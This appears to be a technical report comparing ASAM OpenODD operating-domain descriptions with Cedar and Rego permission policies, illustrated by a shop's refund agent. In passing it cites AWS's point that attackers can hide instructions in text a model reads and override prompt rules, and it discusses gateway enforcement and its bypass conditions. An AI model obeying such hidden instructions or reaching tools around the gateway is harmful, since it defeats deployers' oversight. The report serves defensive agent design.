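# Operating domain languages and permission policy languages for AI agents: ASAM OpenODD, Cedar and Open Policy Agent

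## What operating domains and permission policies each describe

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out, usually by calling tools such as a search index, a customer database or a payment service. Whoever deploys an agent has to state its limits in a form that software can check. Two branches of engineering already have languages for stating such limits. Makers of automated vehicles describe an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which they designed a vehicle to drive itself. ASAM (2025), a standards body for automotive development and testing, publishes a machine-readable format called OpenODD for these descriptions. Security engineers write permission policies, rules that allow or deny requests, in languages such as Cedar, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), or Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent.

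Operating domains and permission policies are different kinds of statements, although both list conditions that either hold or fail in a given case. A deployer who confuses them can give an agent permission to do things nobody has shown it can do.

### Operating domains

The usual definition of an ODD comes from J3016, a document from the engineering society SAE International that also defines six levels of driving automation. (ISO publishes a technically equivalent text as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.) An ODD is the set of operating conditions for which the makers specifically designed a driving automation system or one of its features. These conditions may concern the weather, the location, the time of day, and the kinds of traffic or road that must be present or absent. ASAM gives the example of a low-speed shuttle whose ODD is urban areas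 with predefined routes, including pedestrians and cyclists. Its other example is a motorway driving system whose ODD is a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions.

An ODD belongs to a feature, and each feature has exactly one. ASAM therefore considers it a mistake to say that a motorway feature has "multiple ODDs" for day and night, because its single ODD includes both. The rule applies fairly well to agents. An agent that answers product questions in six languages but issues refunds only in English has two features, and each needs its own ODD.

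The operational domain (OD) is the actual conditions in the places where people may use the system, and it usually differs from the ODD. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), known as ISO 34503, adds the current operational domain (COD), which is the conditions around the vehicle at this moment. For example, a shuttle's makers might design it for light rain only, which the standard defines as less than 2.5 millimetres an hour. Thunderstorms in the city where it runs are part of the OD. If rain is now falling at 4 millimetres an hour, that rain is part of the COD, and comparing the COD with the ODD shows that the shuttle has left its design conditions.

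The comparison often involves several attributes at once. An attribute is a named property with a value, such as speed or rainfall. ISO's example is a vehicle with a maximum speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. At 60 km/h, this vehicle is inside its ODD in dry weather but leaves it when rain starts. ISO expects the system to anticipate such a boundary early enough to hand control to a person who is ready to take over, switch to a mode with lower performance, or bring the vehicle to a stable stop.

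J3016 defines an ODD only by the conditions its makers designed for, which suggests a statement of intention, but in practice engineers treat it as a claim that needs evidence. Guidance from the University of York calls for developers to demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions and detects when they no longer hold. If the demonstration fails, the developers may have to narrow the conditions. ISO also calls for tests inside the boundary, across it and outside it, where testers confirm that the system rejects attempts to switch it on. Yet ISO 34503 does not cover monitoring requirements or the basic test procedures for individual attributes, so a manufacturer could follow its format fully and still have no evidence to support the ODD.

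ASAM and ISO agree that no practical ODD can cover everything that may occur in the OD, so both insist on an objective boundary and some planned behaviour for when the system leaves it.

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) is now used beyond vehicles. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) applies it to the target environment of AI systems generally, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies it to agents in banks and insurers. For these agents, the ODD records the agent's purpose, the data it works on, the customers it serves, the jurisdictions they fall under, the scope of its task and the consequences of failure. The agent should recognise when a request lies outside its assessed domain and then halt, refuse or escalate. Recognising this is hard because there is no equivalent of a rain gauge for detecting that a customer belongs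 to a population on which nobody assessed the agent.

### Permission policies

An access-control policy specifies who may do what to which resource. Every Cedar request has four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource and the context (the circumstances). If an agent requests a 120-dollar refund on behalf of a logged-in employee called John, John is the principal, processing a refund is the action, the shop's refund system is the resource, and the context records the amount. Cedar's policy engine, the program that evaluates requests against the rules, returns either Allow or Deny. It denies any request that no rule expressly permits, which is called default deny. Open Policy Agent accepts any structured data as input and can also return structured data as its decision, such as a list of the servers that break a security rule.

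For an AI agent, the requests are tool calls. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* begins by observing that a language model cannot affect the outside world directly. The model produces text, and a program called an orchestrator turns some of that text into tool calls. Every tool call passes through a gateway, which sends the request to the policy engine and enforces the engine's decision by forwarding the call to the tool or blocking it. Open Policy Agent also separates policy decisions from enforcement.

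Checking permissions at the gateway keeps the model out of the decision and gives auditors one place to look. AWS argues that security engineers have to treat the model as an untrusted actor, because it can produce a harmful action with no sign of uncertainty and because an attacker can hide instructions in the text it reads. Instructions in the prompt are a weak defence, since the same attacks can override them. Checks inside each tool's code are stronger, but they become hard to audit once there are many tools.

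The argument is sound if two conditions hold. First, the agent must have no way to reach a tool except through the gateway, because the policy governs only the calls that pass through it. Second, the facts given to the engine must be reliable. John's identity comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, but the refund amount comes from the model's own tool call. This does little harm, because the tool will pay out the same amount that the policy checks. Relying on the model is riskier when it supplies information about the world, such as the reason the customer gave.

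### Competence and authority

An ODD is a claim that a system is competent in certain conditions because it was built and tested for them, and tests can show that the claim is false. A policy grants authority for a request to go ahead. Tests can show that the grant was unwise or that the person who issued it had no right to, but not that it is false. When a manager doubles a spending limit in a policy, the agent immediately has the higher limit, but adding snow to an ODD doesn't make a vehicle competent to drive in it.

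An agent can be authorised to do something it is not competent to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose owners evaluated and authorised it on certain assumptions about volatility, liquidity and data quality. Then a severe disruption hits the market. The agent's model, strategy, tools and credentials have not changed, so a policy that checks only those would keep allowing every trade. But the owners' evidence that the agent trades well came from different market conditions, so it no longer applies. Shajari proposes that the agent's authority should shrink automatically in such a case, by limiting it to smaller positions, requiring human approval of each trade, or allowing it only to make recommendations. So far Shajari has tested the idea in one domain, with a simulated broker.

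The reverse case is more ordinary. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that look after computer systems, describes an investigating agent with read-only access. Letting it choose its own diagnostic queries makes it more capable but gives it no authority to change anything. It might find a fault and know how to repair it, but still have to leave the repair to someone else. The survey also describes a simpler kind of program that has no general diagnostic ability but is allowed to carry out one pre-approved recovery action. This program can reasonably have more authority than the investigator, even though it is less capable.

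Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) argue in *AI-GRACE* that an organisation deploying an agent needs demonstrated technical support, permission under law, contract and its own policy, and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk. None of these establishes the others, and the organisation may authorise less than it could support. In their example of a fictional bank assistant, they rate the bank's existing payment services as sufficient but the assistant's connection to them as "not yet demonstrated", and the bank authorises only engineering and evaluation for now. They have not tested the method on real deployments, but the distinction between support, permission and acceptance of risk does not depend on it.

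Crossing the boundary also has different consequences in each case. When a policy engine denies a tool call, the call does not happen, and usually nothing else changes. A car that leaves its ODD at 100 km/h has to keep driving for some seconds while a person takes over or it finds a place to stop, so J3016 lets a system operate outside its ODD for a time during this fallback. Agents fall somewhere between the two. An agent can easily refuse a single refund, but one that discovers halfway through a long task that it cannot handle the work may have to clean up what it has already done before it stops.

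The wording of a condition does not always show whether it concerns competence or authority. The speed limit in ISO's rain example reads just like a permission. ISO also allows a city council to write an ODD as part of a procurement specification, in which case the ODD states what the council requires of any vehicle rather than describing a particular one. To tell competence from authority, one has to ask why the condition is there and what would justify relaxing it.

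### The refund agent

From here on, this report uses the example of an online shop's customer-service agent. The agent may refund at most 500 US dollars per order and at most 2,000 dollars in 24 hours. It may refund only orders in US dollars, and only when the customer writes in English, the only language the shop tested it in.

| Condition | Kind | What a checker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Up to and including 500 US dollars per order | Authority | The amount of the refund |
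| At most 2,000 US dollars in 24 hours | Authority | Earlier refunds and their times |
| Orders in US dollars only | Authority | The currency of the order |
| Requests in English only | Competence | The language of the customer's message |

The first three conditions are the shop's choices about what the agent may do. A refund of 650 dollars is no harder to process than one of 450, but the shop has decided how much the agent may give away. The currency condition is the least clear of the three. It counts as a limit of authority here because the shop has authorized refunds only on dollar orders, but the same words would express a limit of competence if the shop had left out other currencies because it never tested them. The language condition is a limit of competence because the shop is willing to refund Spanish speakers but does not know whether the agent understands their complaints.

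Requests that exceed a permission limit and requests that fall outside the operating domain need different remedies. If an English-speaking customer asks for 650 dollars, a supervisor can approve the amount and the agent can carry on. If a customer writes in Spanish about a 40-dollar order, approving the amount does not solve the problem, and the case should go to someone who reads Spanish. A shop could write the language condition into its policy and have the gateway enforce it, which is probably sensible. But the policy would not show where the rule came from, and a year later a manager who wants to please Spanish-speaking customers may delete it, treating it as one more permission to widen. The gateway also cannot tell the language from the tool call, which contains an order number and an amount but not the customer's message. Some component has to identify the language and attach it to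 the request, and if the model does this, the check depends on the component that AWS advises against trusting.

Small wording errors matter too. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a very similar example, in which refunds must be 500 dollars or less. The accompanying rule allows only amounts under 500, so the engine denies a refund of exactly 500 dollars even though it meets the requirement.

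Five questions about any candidate language follow from the example:

1. Does it have typed attributes? An author should be able to declare that the amount is a number and that the language comes from a fixed list, so that software can catch a rule that mixes them up.
2. Can it express units? AWS's rule compares the amount with a bare 500, and only the surrounding text mentions dollars.
3. Which logical operators does it offer for joining conditions, making exceptions and ruling things out?
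4. Is a specification verifiable? ASAM uses the word for attributes that one can measure and check. Among policy engineers the stress falls on proof, for example that a rule can never apply or that a new version allows nothing the old one refused. The refund agent needs verification in both senses.
5. What tool support exists? A shop that writes its four conditions in an elegant notation with no validator, no test runner and no gateway able to read it has written documentation.

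## Writing an operating domain in ASAM OpenODD and related formats

A written ODD needs a vocabulary, a way to build statements from it, and an encoding that software can load. For road vehicles, three standards bodies have divided this work, with some overlap.

The vocabulary came first, in *PAS 1883:2020 Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system* (2020) from BSI, the British national standards body. It sets out a minimum taxonomy, the ordered list of attributes from which authors build an ODD. BSI wrote it for organisations that run vehicle trials, developers of vehicles at SAE levels 3 and 4 (which drive themselves, but only inside an ODD) and their suppliers. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that BSI can produce quickly when an industry needs one. BSI reissued PAS 1883 as guidance in 2025.

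ISO 34503, published in 2023, also contains a taxonomy and adds requirements for writing statements with it. Its format is structured natural language, meaning ordinary words in fixed patterns, so that a city official can read it without knowing how to program. According to ASAM, OpenODD files are mainly for computers to process, but people should still be able to read them.

OpenODD took more than three years to get from concept to standard. University of Warwick's *Autonomous vehicle safety standard concept enables tests needed to be road ready* (2022) announced the concept on 1 February 2022. ASAM noted that a working group still had to turn it into a standard. The group started in August 2022, based on a proposal by Siddartha Khastgir of Warwick. Its 22 members included Volkswagen, Bosch, the UK's Met Office and Oxfordshire County Council. The public review was scheduled for January 2024,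 but reviewers eventually had until 17 February 2025, and ASAM released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025. Some papers from the autumn of 2025 still build on the concept or call the standard "forthcoming", so an article about OpenODD may describe the concept rather than the released standard.

### The taxonomy and the target domain

ISO's taxonomy has three top-level branches. Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as junctions, lane markings and temporary road layouts. It includes traffic lights and movable bridges, even though they change. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

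ISO lets the writer of an operating domain choose how far down the taxonomy to specify an attribute. A city council buying a shuttle service might write only "rain", while the manufacturer gives a rate in millimetres per hour. Whoever picks the broader attribute is also responsible for the predefined attributes beneath it, so a council that writes "rain" has asked for a shuttle that can cope with the heaviest rain in the taxonomy.

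ASAM's OpenODD concept paper identifies a weakness in the taxonomies that existed when its project group was working. They arranged attributes in trees, but the relation between parent and child varied within a tree, and nobody had formally defined it. This matters because a rule about a parent also applies to everything below it. An operating domain that excludes junctions also excludes T-junctions and roundabouts, which is correct only if everything filed under "junction" is a kind of junction. If traffic lights were filed there because they often occur at junctions, the same rule would exclude a pedestrian crossing with lights on a straight road.

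The group proposed that a child should always be a type of its parent. It also proposed separate trees for concepts that are either in the ODD or not, such as rain, and for the quantities that describe those concepts, such as rainfall rate, with their data types and units.

The online shop can reuse very little of the road taxonomy for its refund agent. Connectivity carries over, since the agent needs to reach the payment service, but the shop would have to write most of the other categories itself, such as the language of the message, the type of request and perhaps the type of product. An ISO annex on "operational design conditions" adds aspects internal to the vehicle. The agent's equivalent would be the version of the language model that the shop tested.

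Besides the ODD, the OD and the COD, ISO 34503 defines the target operational domain (TOD), which is the set of conditions in which somebody expects to deploy a system. An OD, by contrast, can be any set of conditions, including the artificial ones of a test track. Different systems may have to work in the same TOD.

ISO is not quite consistent about whether the TOD or the ODD should be larger. It says that the TOD will often contain the whole ODD and more, but also that one can expect the ODD of any vehicle operating there to contain the whole TOD. The first remark describes what usually happens, and the second describes a requirement that a buyer might set. Where the TOD is larger, ISO calls for measures to reduce the risk. The shop's TOD is the customers it has, some of whom write in Spanish. Before launch, the shop can study last year's messages and work out how many cases per day the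 agent will have to hand over. The COD, by contrast, exists only when a particular message arrives.

### What the concept paper required of a language

For the concept paper, ASAM's project group collected requirements with test engineers, safety engineers, data scientists, regulators and other likely users in mind. The group voted to set some aside and sorted the collection into clusters. The paper's table has fifteen clusters, but the number in its text is thirteen. The right-hand column below applies each cluster to the refund agent.

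| Cluster | Requirement | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human readability | People who do not program can follow the text | The head of customer service can review it |
| Machine readability and query | Software can parse the text and ask about attributes | A monitor can ask whether Spanish is inside |
| Composability | Authors can combine ODDs and reuse named parts | Two features share one list of languages |
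| Parameters and templates | Names stand in for values until somebody uses the ODD | Each national branch fills in its own language |
| Conditional statements | One attribute can narrow the range of another | Refund requests narrow the languages to English |
| Extensible taxonomy | Authors can add attributes and values | The shop adds "damaged in transit" |
| Binary boundary | Every situation is either inside or outside | A half-Spanish message gets a definite answer |
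| Classes, metrics, data types and units | Concepts stay separate from their measurements | "Delivery delay" stays separate from the number of days |
| Probability, uncertainty and risk | Authors can add optional qualifiers | A detector is 90 per cent sure of English |
| Class hierarchy | A statement about a category covers its types | "Electronics" covers phones |
| Functions | A condition can call outside code | A condition calls the language detector |
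| Operators | The language has arithmetic, comparison and logic | "English and not a business order" |
| Permissive and restrictive statements | Authors decide how to treat what they leave out | Portuguese, if nobody listed it, is in or out |
| Scenario-based testing | Test scenarios can refer to the ODD | Test conversations carry a label, inside or outside |
| OpenX compatibility | The language fits ASAM's other simulation standards | None |

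ASAM made a binary decision, inside or outside the ODD, part of the core language and left probabilities to an optional extension. If a language detector gives a 90 per cent probability that a message is in English, somebody therefore has to choose a threshold for deciding whether the message is inside the ODD. A binary decision seems right for anything that has to trigger a handover. But the threshold deserves as much scrutiny as the word "English", and it may end up in the detector's code, where nobody reviewing the ODD will see it.

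The paper also gives a workable definition of a "complete" ODD. An ODD cannot cover everything in the OD, but it can be complete relative to its taxonomy if it places every attribute in the taxonomy inside or outside the boundary.

Combining ODDs is harder than it looks. In ASAM's example, one ODD covers motorways in sunshine at up to 130 km/h, and another covers urban roads in sunshine or rain at up to 50 km/h. Somebody who merged them attribute by attribute would get motorways and urban roads, sunshine and rain, and speeds up to 130. The result would include driving at 130 km/h on a wet motorway, which is outside both of the original ODDs. ASAM's composed ODD instead keeps rain attached to urban roads and each speed range attached to its own type of road. In the notation of sets, if the first ODD allows roads R₁ in weather W₁ and the second allows roads R₂ in weather W₂, the correct combination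 is

(R₁ × W₁) ∪ (R₂ × W₂),

which is usually smaller than (R₁ ∪ R₂) × (W₁ ∪ W₂). The shop would face the same trap if it merged the ODD for product questions, which covers six languages, with the ODD for refunds, which covers only English. A careless merger would put Spanish refunds inside the domain, though the shop had never tested them.

The requirement for functions lets an ODD depend on something that the language cannot calculate. One of ASAM's examples requires the vehicle's speed to stay below 95 per cent of the local limit, and a function from an outside library supplies the limit. The refund agent would need such a function for its language condition. The meaning of the ODD then depends partly on outside code, so if the shop replaces its language detector, the ODD's boundary changes even though its text has not.

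ASAM also wanted authors to be able to define metrics, and functions serve this purpose. Some metrics measure the ODD, such as the share of German road kilometres it covers. Others measure how well a system detects the ODD's boundary: how often it reports being inside when it is outside, how often it makes the opposite mistake, and how long it takes to detect that it has left. For the refund agent, the first error rate would be the share of foreign-language messages that the detector passes as English. The delay would be the number of messages it needs to detect a customer's switch to Spanish.

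Another group of metrics concerns test coverage. An ODD lists conditions, such as a T-junction with passenger cars, and a scenario adds behaviour, such as a car that pulls out without looking. To measure how well a set of scenarios covers an ODD, ASAM suggests dividing each attribute into classes, treating every combination of classes as a bin, and requiring perhaps ten occurrences in each bin. The number of bins grows quickly, and ten attributes with three classes each give 59,049 bins, which would require more than half a million occurrences. ASAM lets authors weight the bins by how often they occur in practice, which helps, but deployers still have a good reason to leave out any attribute the ODD doesn't need.

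### One rule in two trial syntaxes

The project group accepted the relevant proposals and left the choice of notation to the standardisation project. The concept paper therefore gives most of its examples in two trial syntaxes, neither of which is the syntax of the standard.

Take the rule that the vehicle must not drive on a motorway in rain. The first trial syntax borrows from OpenSCENARIO 2.0, ASAM's language for describing test scenarios:

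```
keep(weather.rain != none => road != motorway)
```

The word `keep` introduces a constraint that must always hold, `!=` means "is not", and the arrow means "if … then". If the rain is anything other than "none", then the road is not a motorway. The writer of a constraint has to declare the possible values beforehand. For rain these are none, light, moderate and heavy, so `!= none` covers the last three. Elsewhere, the paper uses the logically equivalent form that if the road is a motorway, the rain is "none". Both forms rule out only a motorway in rain.

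The second trial syntax is closer to English:

```
SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain
```

ASAM defines the meaning of an ODD by analogy with SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The ODD works like a `WHERE` clause that selects rows from an imagined table with a row for every possible situation. The selected rows are the situations inside the ODD. Among the supporting keywords, `INCLUDE` loads a taxonomy or another ODD, `ADDCOND` extends the taxonomy, `MEASURE` assigns a unit, and `TAG` names a group of conditions for later use. `DETERMINE` defines a concept from measurements, for example heavy rain as more than 5 millimetres an hour with droplets larger than 1 millimetre.

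The two versions agree about motorways but may differ about city roads. The `keep` line removes wet motorways and leaves city roads unchanged. The `SUITABLE` line does not include city roads, so whether a city road in rain is inside the ODD depends on how the file treats unspecified conditions.

Two 2021 papers, both titled *A two-level abstraction ODD definition language*, had already combined readable statements with query semantics. According to *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025), Irvine and colleagues proposed a human-readable language for ODDs, and Schwalb and colleagues extended it with semantics based on SQL. Khastgir, who later proposed the OpenODD standard, was an author of both papers. This approach lets a regulator review a readable statement while a computer runs the corresponding query, but the regulator has to trust that the two mean the same thing.

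The concept paper itself shows how easily two notations drift apart when people translate between them by hand:

- In one example, the first syntax limits speed in heavy rain to a range from 0 to 60 km/h, while the second requires a speed below 60. They disagree about a vehicle travelling at exactly 60, which is the same slip as in AWS's rule about 500-dollar refunds.
- Another example defines "too cold". The explanation and the first syntax put the threshold at 20 degrees Celsius, and the second puts it at minus 20.
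- In an ODD for a T-junction, the first syntax requires left-hand traffic and the second declares left-hand traffic unsuitable.
- A weather example joins three ODDs that rule out storms, snow, and anything more than light rain. The second syntax joins them with AND, so all three limits apply. The first offers a version using the word "union", and a tool that took this word in its mathematical sense would accept a storm as long as no snow fell.

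These are slips in a draft, and some are probably typing errors. But specialists made them while translating examples only a few lines long, and a real ODD is far longer.

### What version 1.0.0 specifies

OpenODD 1.0.0 separates the content of an ODD from its notation. Its core is a data model in UML, a diagram language for showing kinds of objects and the relations between them. The model defines how taxonomies and related concepts fit together. The standard also explains how to represent the same elements in YAML (a plain-text format that uses indentation to show structure), in tables such as spreadsheets, and in the OpenSCENARIO language. ASAM intends authors to be able to translate a specification between formats. A regulator could then review a spreadsheet while a test tool loads the YAML version, without anyone having to retype the rules.

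The first trial syntax was modelled on OpenSCENARIO, so it is related to one of these three formats. Nothing in ASAM's list corresponds to the `SUITABLE` notation. Tools can't be expected to accept either trial line if it is copied into an OpenODD file.

The model covers the OD, COD and TOD as well as the ODD, so one taxonomy can describe the design limits, the place of deployment and the situation at a given moment. Comparing them requires the same terms for the same things. Authors state the limits in modular rules that include or exclude particular conditions. ASAM also provides for translation between human languages, so that a rule written in German keeps its meaning for a reader in Japan.

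Cognisarc's *Welcome to the OpenODD DSL Documentation* describes a commercial editor that follows the ASAM standard. An author first builds a taxonomy from enumerations (fixed lists of values), records, quantities and units. The author then creates a named module and divides it into sections, as *Define an ODD Module* explains. Each section is either an include or an exclude section, and joins its conditions with AND or OR. To write a condition, the author picks an attribute from the imported taxonomy, chooses a type of expression and enters a value, with a unit where one applies. Modules can contain other modules.

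The editor writes the taxonomy and the modules to separate YAML files. *YAML Generation in OpenODD DSL* notes that modules and conditions both have an "active" switch, but only the module's switch affects the output. A condition that is switched off inside an active module therefore still appears in the exported file.

Rafie and colleagues published a YAML example for a parking assistant, in a format that they had refined toward OpenODD's YAML but not yet fully aligned with it. One module lists supported conditions, such as a parking lot longer than 12 metres. Another lists unsupported ones, such as a snow-covered surface combined with a position on the shoulder. A top-level module includes the first and excludes the second. In the same style, the motorway rule would look like this:

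```yaml
motorway_in_rain:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    road_type: motorway
    rain:
      - light
      - moderate
      - heavy

design_domain:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    - supported_roads
  EXCLUDE_OR:
    - motorway_in_rain
```

The first module describes the situation to avoid. Both of its conditions must hold, and the three values under `rain` are alternatives. The second module removes motorways in rain from a set of supported roads, which the author would define elsewhere. This version is longer than either trial syntax, but every part has a name, and another ODD can reuse `motorway_in_rain`.

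`INCLUDE_AND` in the first module only makes wet motorways part of that module, which the second module then excludes from the ODD. A reviewer who reads only the first module could easily take it for permission to drive on motorways in rain, so descriptive module names matter more here than in most configuration files. Because the structure is explicit, software such as Rafie and colleagues' VeriODD can translate it into logic.

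### Templates in Pkl

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) criticizes standards such as ISO 34503 for relying on natural language and giving tools no standard way to exchange ODDs. OpenODD was still forthcoming when the paper was written. The paper uses an existing language, Pkl, which Apple developed for configuring its smartphone product line. Pkl lets an author write a template with types, permitted ranges and default values, fill it in for a particular case, and export the result to a plain format such as JSON or YAML.

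Their template follows the ISO taxonomy, with one file each for scenery, environment and dynamic elements. Lane width must be between 2.7 and 3.2, and defaults to 2.7. The speed limit must be between 0 and a global maximum of 30. The direction of travel is either right-hand or left-hand and has no default, so anyone writing an ODD has to choose one. The example ODD, for a site in Sweden, sets right-hand travel and a speed limit of 15. When the researchers changed the limit to 31, Pkl produced no ODD and reported the value, the range it violated and the template line that contains the range.

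This check runs when someone writes the ODD, so it catches an author who types 31 but has no effect on a vehicle that drives at 31. It would still be valuable to an organisation with many similar ODDs. The shop's head office could publish a template that lists the tested languages, and each national branch could choose among them. A branch that entered any other language would get an error before the agent went live. Authors can change the template's properties but cannot add new ones, so a misspelt attribute would also cause an error instead of silently becoming a new condition.

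Skoglund and colleagues assessed their method against eight criteria drawn from standards and discussions with assessment experts. They judged that it fully met five, including templates, automatic validation and protection against unintended changes, and partly met the other three. People can read the exported ODD as a tree diagram, but the Pkl code does not refer directly to the ISO taxonomy, so someone has to maintain the correspondence by hand. Pkl has no built-in version management, so traceability depends on outside tools. The method also has no way to compare two ODDs, though the researchers plan to add one.

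The self-assessment is reasonably candid, but it misses a problem with the exported files. The template gives a range for lane width, but the JSON file contains only a single number, 2.8. Anyone who receives only that file cannot tell whether the vehicle handles lanes of exactly 2.8 metres, at least 2.8 metres, or any width in the original range. ASAM's concept paper advised describing sets of values, because fixing one value rarely makes sense in an ODD. Skoglund and colleagues also say their method supports conditional constraints, but none of the published examples includes a rule that links two attributes, such as "no motorway in rain". On this evidence, Pkl is a good way to produce consistent ODD files but a less convincing replacement for a language for expressing conditions.

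### Farms, mines and ships

OpenODD's approach would have little to offer the designer of an agent if it worked only for road vehicles. The most thorough attempt to apply it elsewhere comes from agriculture. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the farm-machinery maker CLAAS and two German universities, reviews the available standards, concludes that none fully meets the needs of farm machines, and adapts the structure of the OpenODD concept.

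Farm machines differ from road vehicles in size and speed. A towed sprayer can be more than 48 metres wide, and farm machines usually move at 20 km/h or less, so they can stop within a short distance. The more important difference is that a car's task is to drive, whereas a combine harvester drives in order to harvest. Harvesting turns standing crop into stubble, so a description of the field that was accurate in the morning is wrong by the afternoon.

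Felske and colleagues kept OpenODD's branches for the environment and dynamic objects but replaced the scenery branch with a broader one called operational context, which contains scenery and a new category, process. They introduced condition-dependent variables to describe how work changes the surroundings. Each has a starting value, an end value and a trigger, such as a lapse of time or a change of state, that moves it from one to the other. They also extended the environment branch to cover disturbances that the work causes, such as dust.

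The researchers test the ODD against scenarios to find gaps. A team starts from a use case, such as tilling a field of wheat stubble, and derives the first version of the ODD from the functional requirements, the machine's capabilities and a hazard analysis. It separately derives scenarios from a layered model of the environment, to which the researchers added a layer for the farming process. If a scenario reveals something the ODD doesn't specify, the team revises the ODD and repeats the comparison until the ODD stops changing.

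An AI agent resembles the harvester more than the car because its work changes the situation it operates in. Once the refund agent has paid out, the order is refunded, and the next message about it arrives in a different situation. A process category would give the shop a natural place to record such changes. Felske and colleagues demonstrate the agricultural framework on constructed examples, so their work does not show that the approach works in practice. They also cite ASAM's earlier concept, not version 1.0.0. They do show that the general structure of an ODD can carry over to another industry, although much of the taxonomy has to be rewritten.

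Other industries have developed similar descriptions without OpenODD. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability (2026)* cites work by Rødseth and colleagues on an "operational envelope" for ships, with a taxonomy for autonomous vessels. In mining, Felske and colleagues report that an industry round table describes the conditions in which collision-avoidance systems must work, such as dust, poor light and reversing vehicles, and illustrates them with storyboards of dangerous situations.

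NATO's standard for the mobility of ground vehicles departs furthest from ASAM's binary boundary. It estimates the probability that a vehicle will get across given terrain, and it records whether each fact about the terrain is measured, inferred or notional. Similar labels would suit the refund agent. The type of product comes from the shop's records, the language of the message is inferred by a classifier, and the reason for the return is only what the customer claims. An ODD that stored all three as plain attribute values would hide that the shop should rely less on the customer's claim.

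## Writing agent permissions in Cedar and in Rego

An OpenODD file describes conditions but doesn't block tool calls. For that, a deployer needs rules that a policy engine can evaluate while the call waits at the gateway. Cedar and Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), can both express such rules. A Cedar request always has the same four parts and is either allowed or denied, and the language is small enough for software to prove properties of a whole set of rules. In Rego, by contrast, the author decides the format of the request and the answer, and how the rules combine.

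### Cedar policies and the schema

A Cedar policy has an effect (`permit` or `forbid`), a scope that limits which principals, actions and resources the policy applies to, and optional conditions in `when` and `unless` clauses. The online shop could start with two policies for its refund agent, using names in the style of AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents.

```cedar
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
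  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds__issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
  context.input.amount <= 500 &&
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "John"
};

forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds__issue_refund",
  resource
)
unless { context.input.currency == "USD" };
```

The permit policy lets John issue refunds of at most 500. `context.input` holds the arguments of the tool call, and the tags hold facts from John's login token. Writing the limit as 500 works if the tool takes whole dollars, because the number's type depends on how the tool declares it. The forbid policy blocks any refund that is not in dollars, and it applies to everybody because it leaves the principal and the resource open. It relies on the shop having added a currency argument to the tool and on the tool rejecting any currency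 that differs from the order's.

In Cedar, principals, actions and resources are entities, each with a type and an identifier, such as `Team::"support"`. An entity can have attributes and parents, so an employee can belong to a team and the team to a department. In a policy's scope, `==` matches one entity, `is` matches any entity of a given type, and `in` matches an entity and all its descendants. The shop would use `principal in Team::"support"` to give the permission to the whole support team, including people who join later.

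*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy's meaning by turning the policy into a single true-or-false expression. A policy with scope S, `when` condition W and `unless` condition U matches a request exactly when S ∧ W ∧ ¬U is true.

A schema declares which types of entity exist, what attributes they have, and which principals, resources and context can accompany each action. A shop that ran Cedar on its own servers might write:

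```cedar
entity Team;
entity Employee in [Team] { refundLimit: Long };
entity Gateway;
action issue_refund appliesTo {
  principal: [Employee],
  resource: [Gateway],
  context: { amount: Long, currency: String }
};
```

`Long` is Cedar's type for whole numbers. With this schema, a policy could compare the amount with the employee's own limit (`context.amount <= principal.refundLimit`) instead of hard-coding 500.

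For each action in the schema, Cedar's validator works out the types of everything a request can contain and checks every policy against them. It rejects policies that misspell an attribute, compare a number with text, or read an optional attribute without first testing that it is present. It also warns about policies that can never match. However, validation is optional, and the engine will evaluate an unvalidated policy.

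### How Cedar reaches a decision

For a request r, the engine applies one rule:

Allow(r) ⇔ (at least one permit policy is true for r) ∧ (no forbid policy is true for r)

In every other case, it denies the request. Suppose the agent, working for John, requests permission to refund 120 dollars. The scope of the permit policy matches, the amount is below 500 and the username is John, so the policy is true. The scope of the forbid policy matches too, but the currency is dollars, so the `unless` clause makes the policy false. With one true permit and no true forbid, the engine returns Allow.

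If the agent asks to refund 650 dollars, the amount condition fails, so the permit policy is false. The forbid policy is false as before. Since no permit policy is true, the engine returns Deny by default. A refund of 120 euros is also denied, because the permit and forbid policies are both true and a forbid always overrides a permit. As AWS points out, the `unless` clause of a forbid policy never grants anything. A request in dollars is exempt from the forbid policy but still needs a permit.

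The 500-dollar limit doesn't stop another permit policy from allowing a larger refund. If a manager later writes a policy that lets the whole support team refund up to 1,000 dollars, John can refund 650, since one matching permit is enough. A limit that must hold whatever policies others add belongs in a forbid policy with the condition `context.input.amount > 500`, so that nobody can raise it without editing that policy.

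A forbid policy also provides more information than a default denial. Cedar returns its decision with the identifiers of the policies that determined it. If a forbid policy blocked the 650-dollar refund, the shop's software could recognise the identifier and send the case to a supervisor. A default denial has no determining policy, so the software couldn't tell from the response whether John had requested too large a refund or a stranger had made the request.

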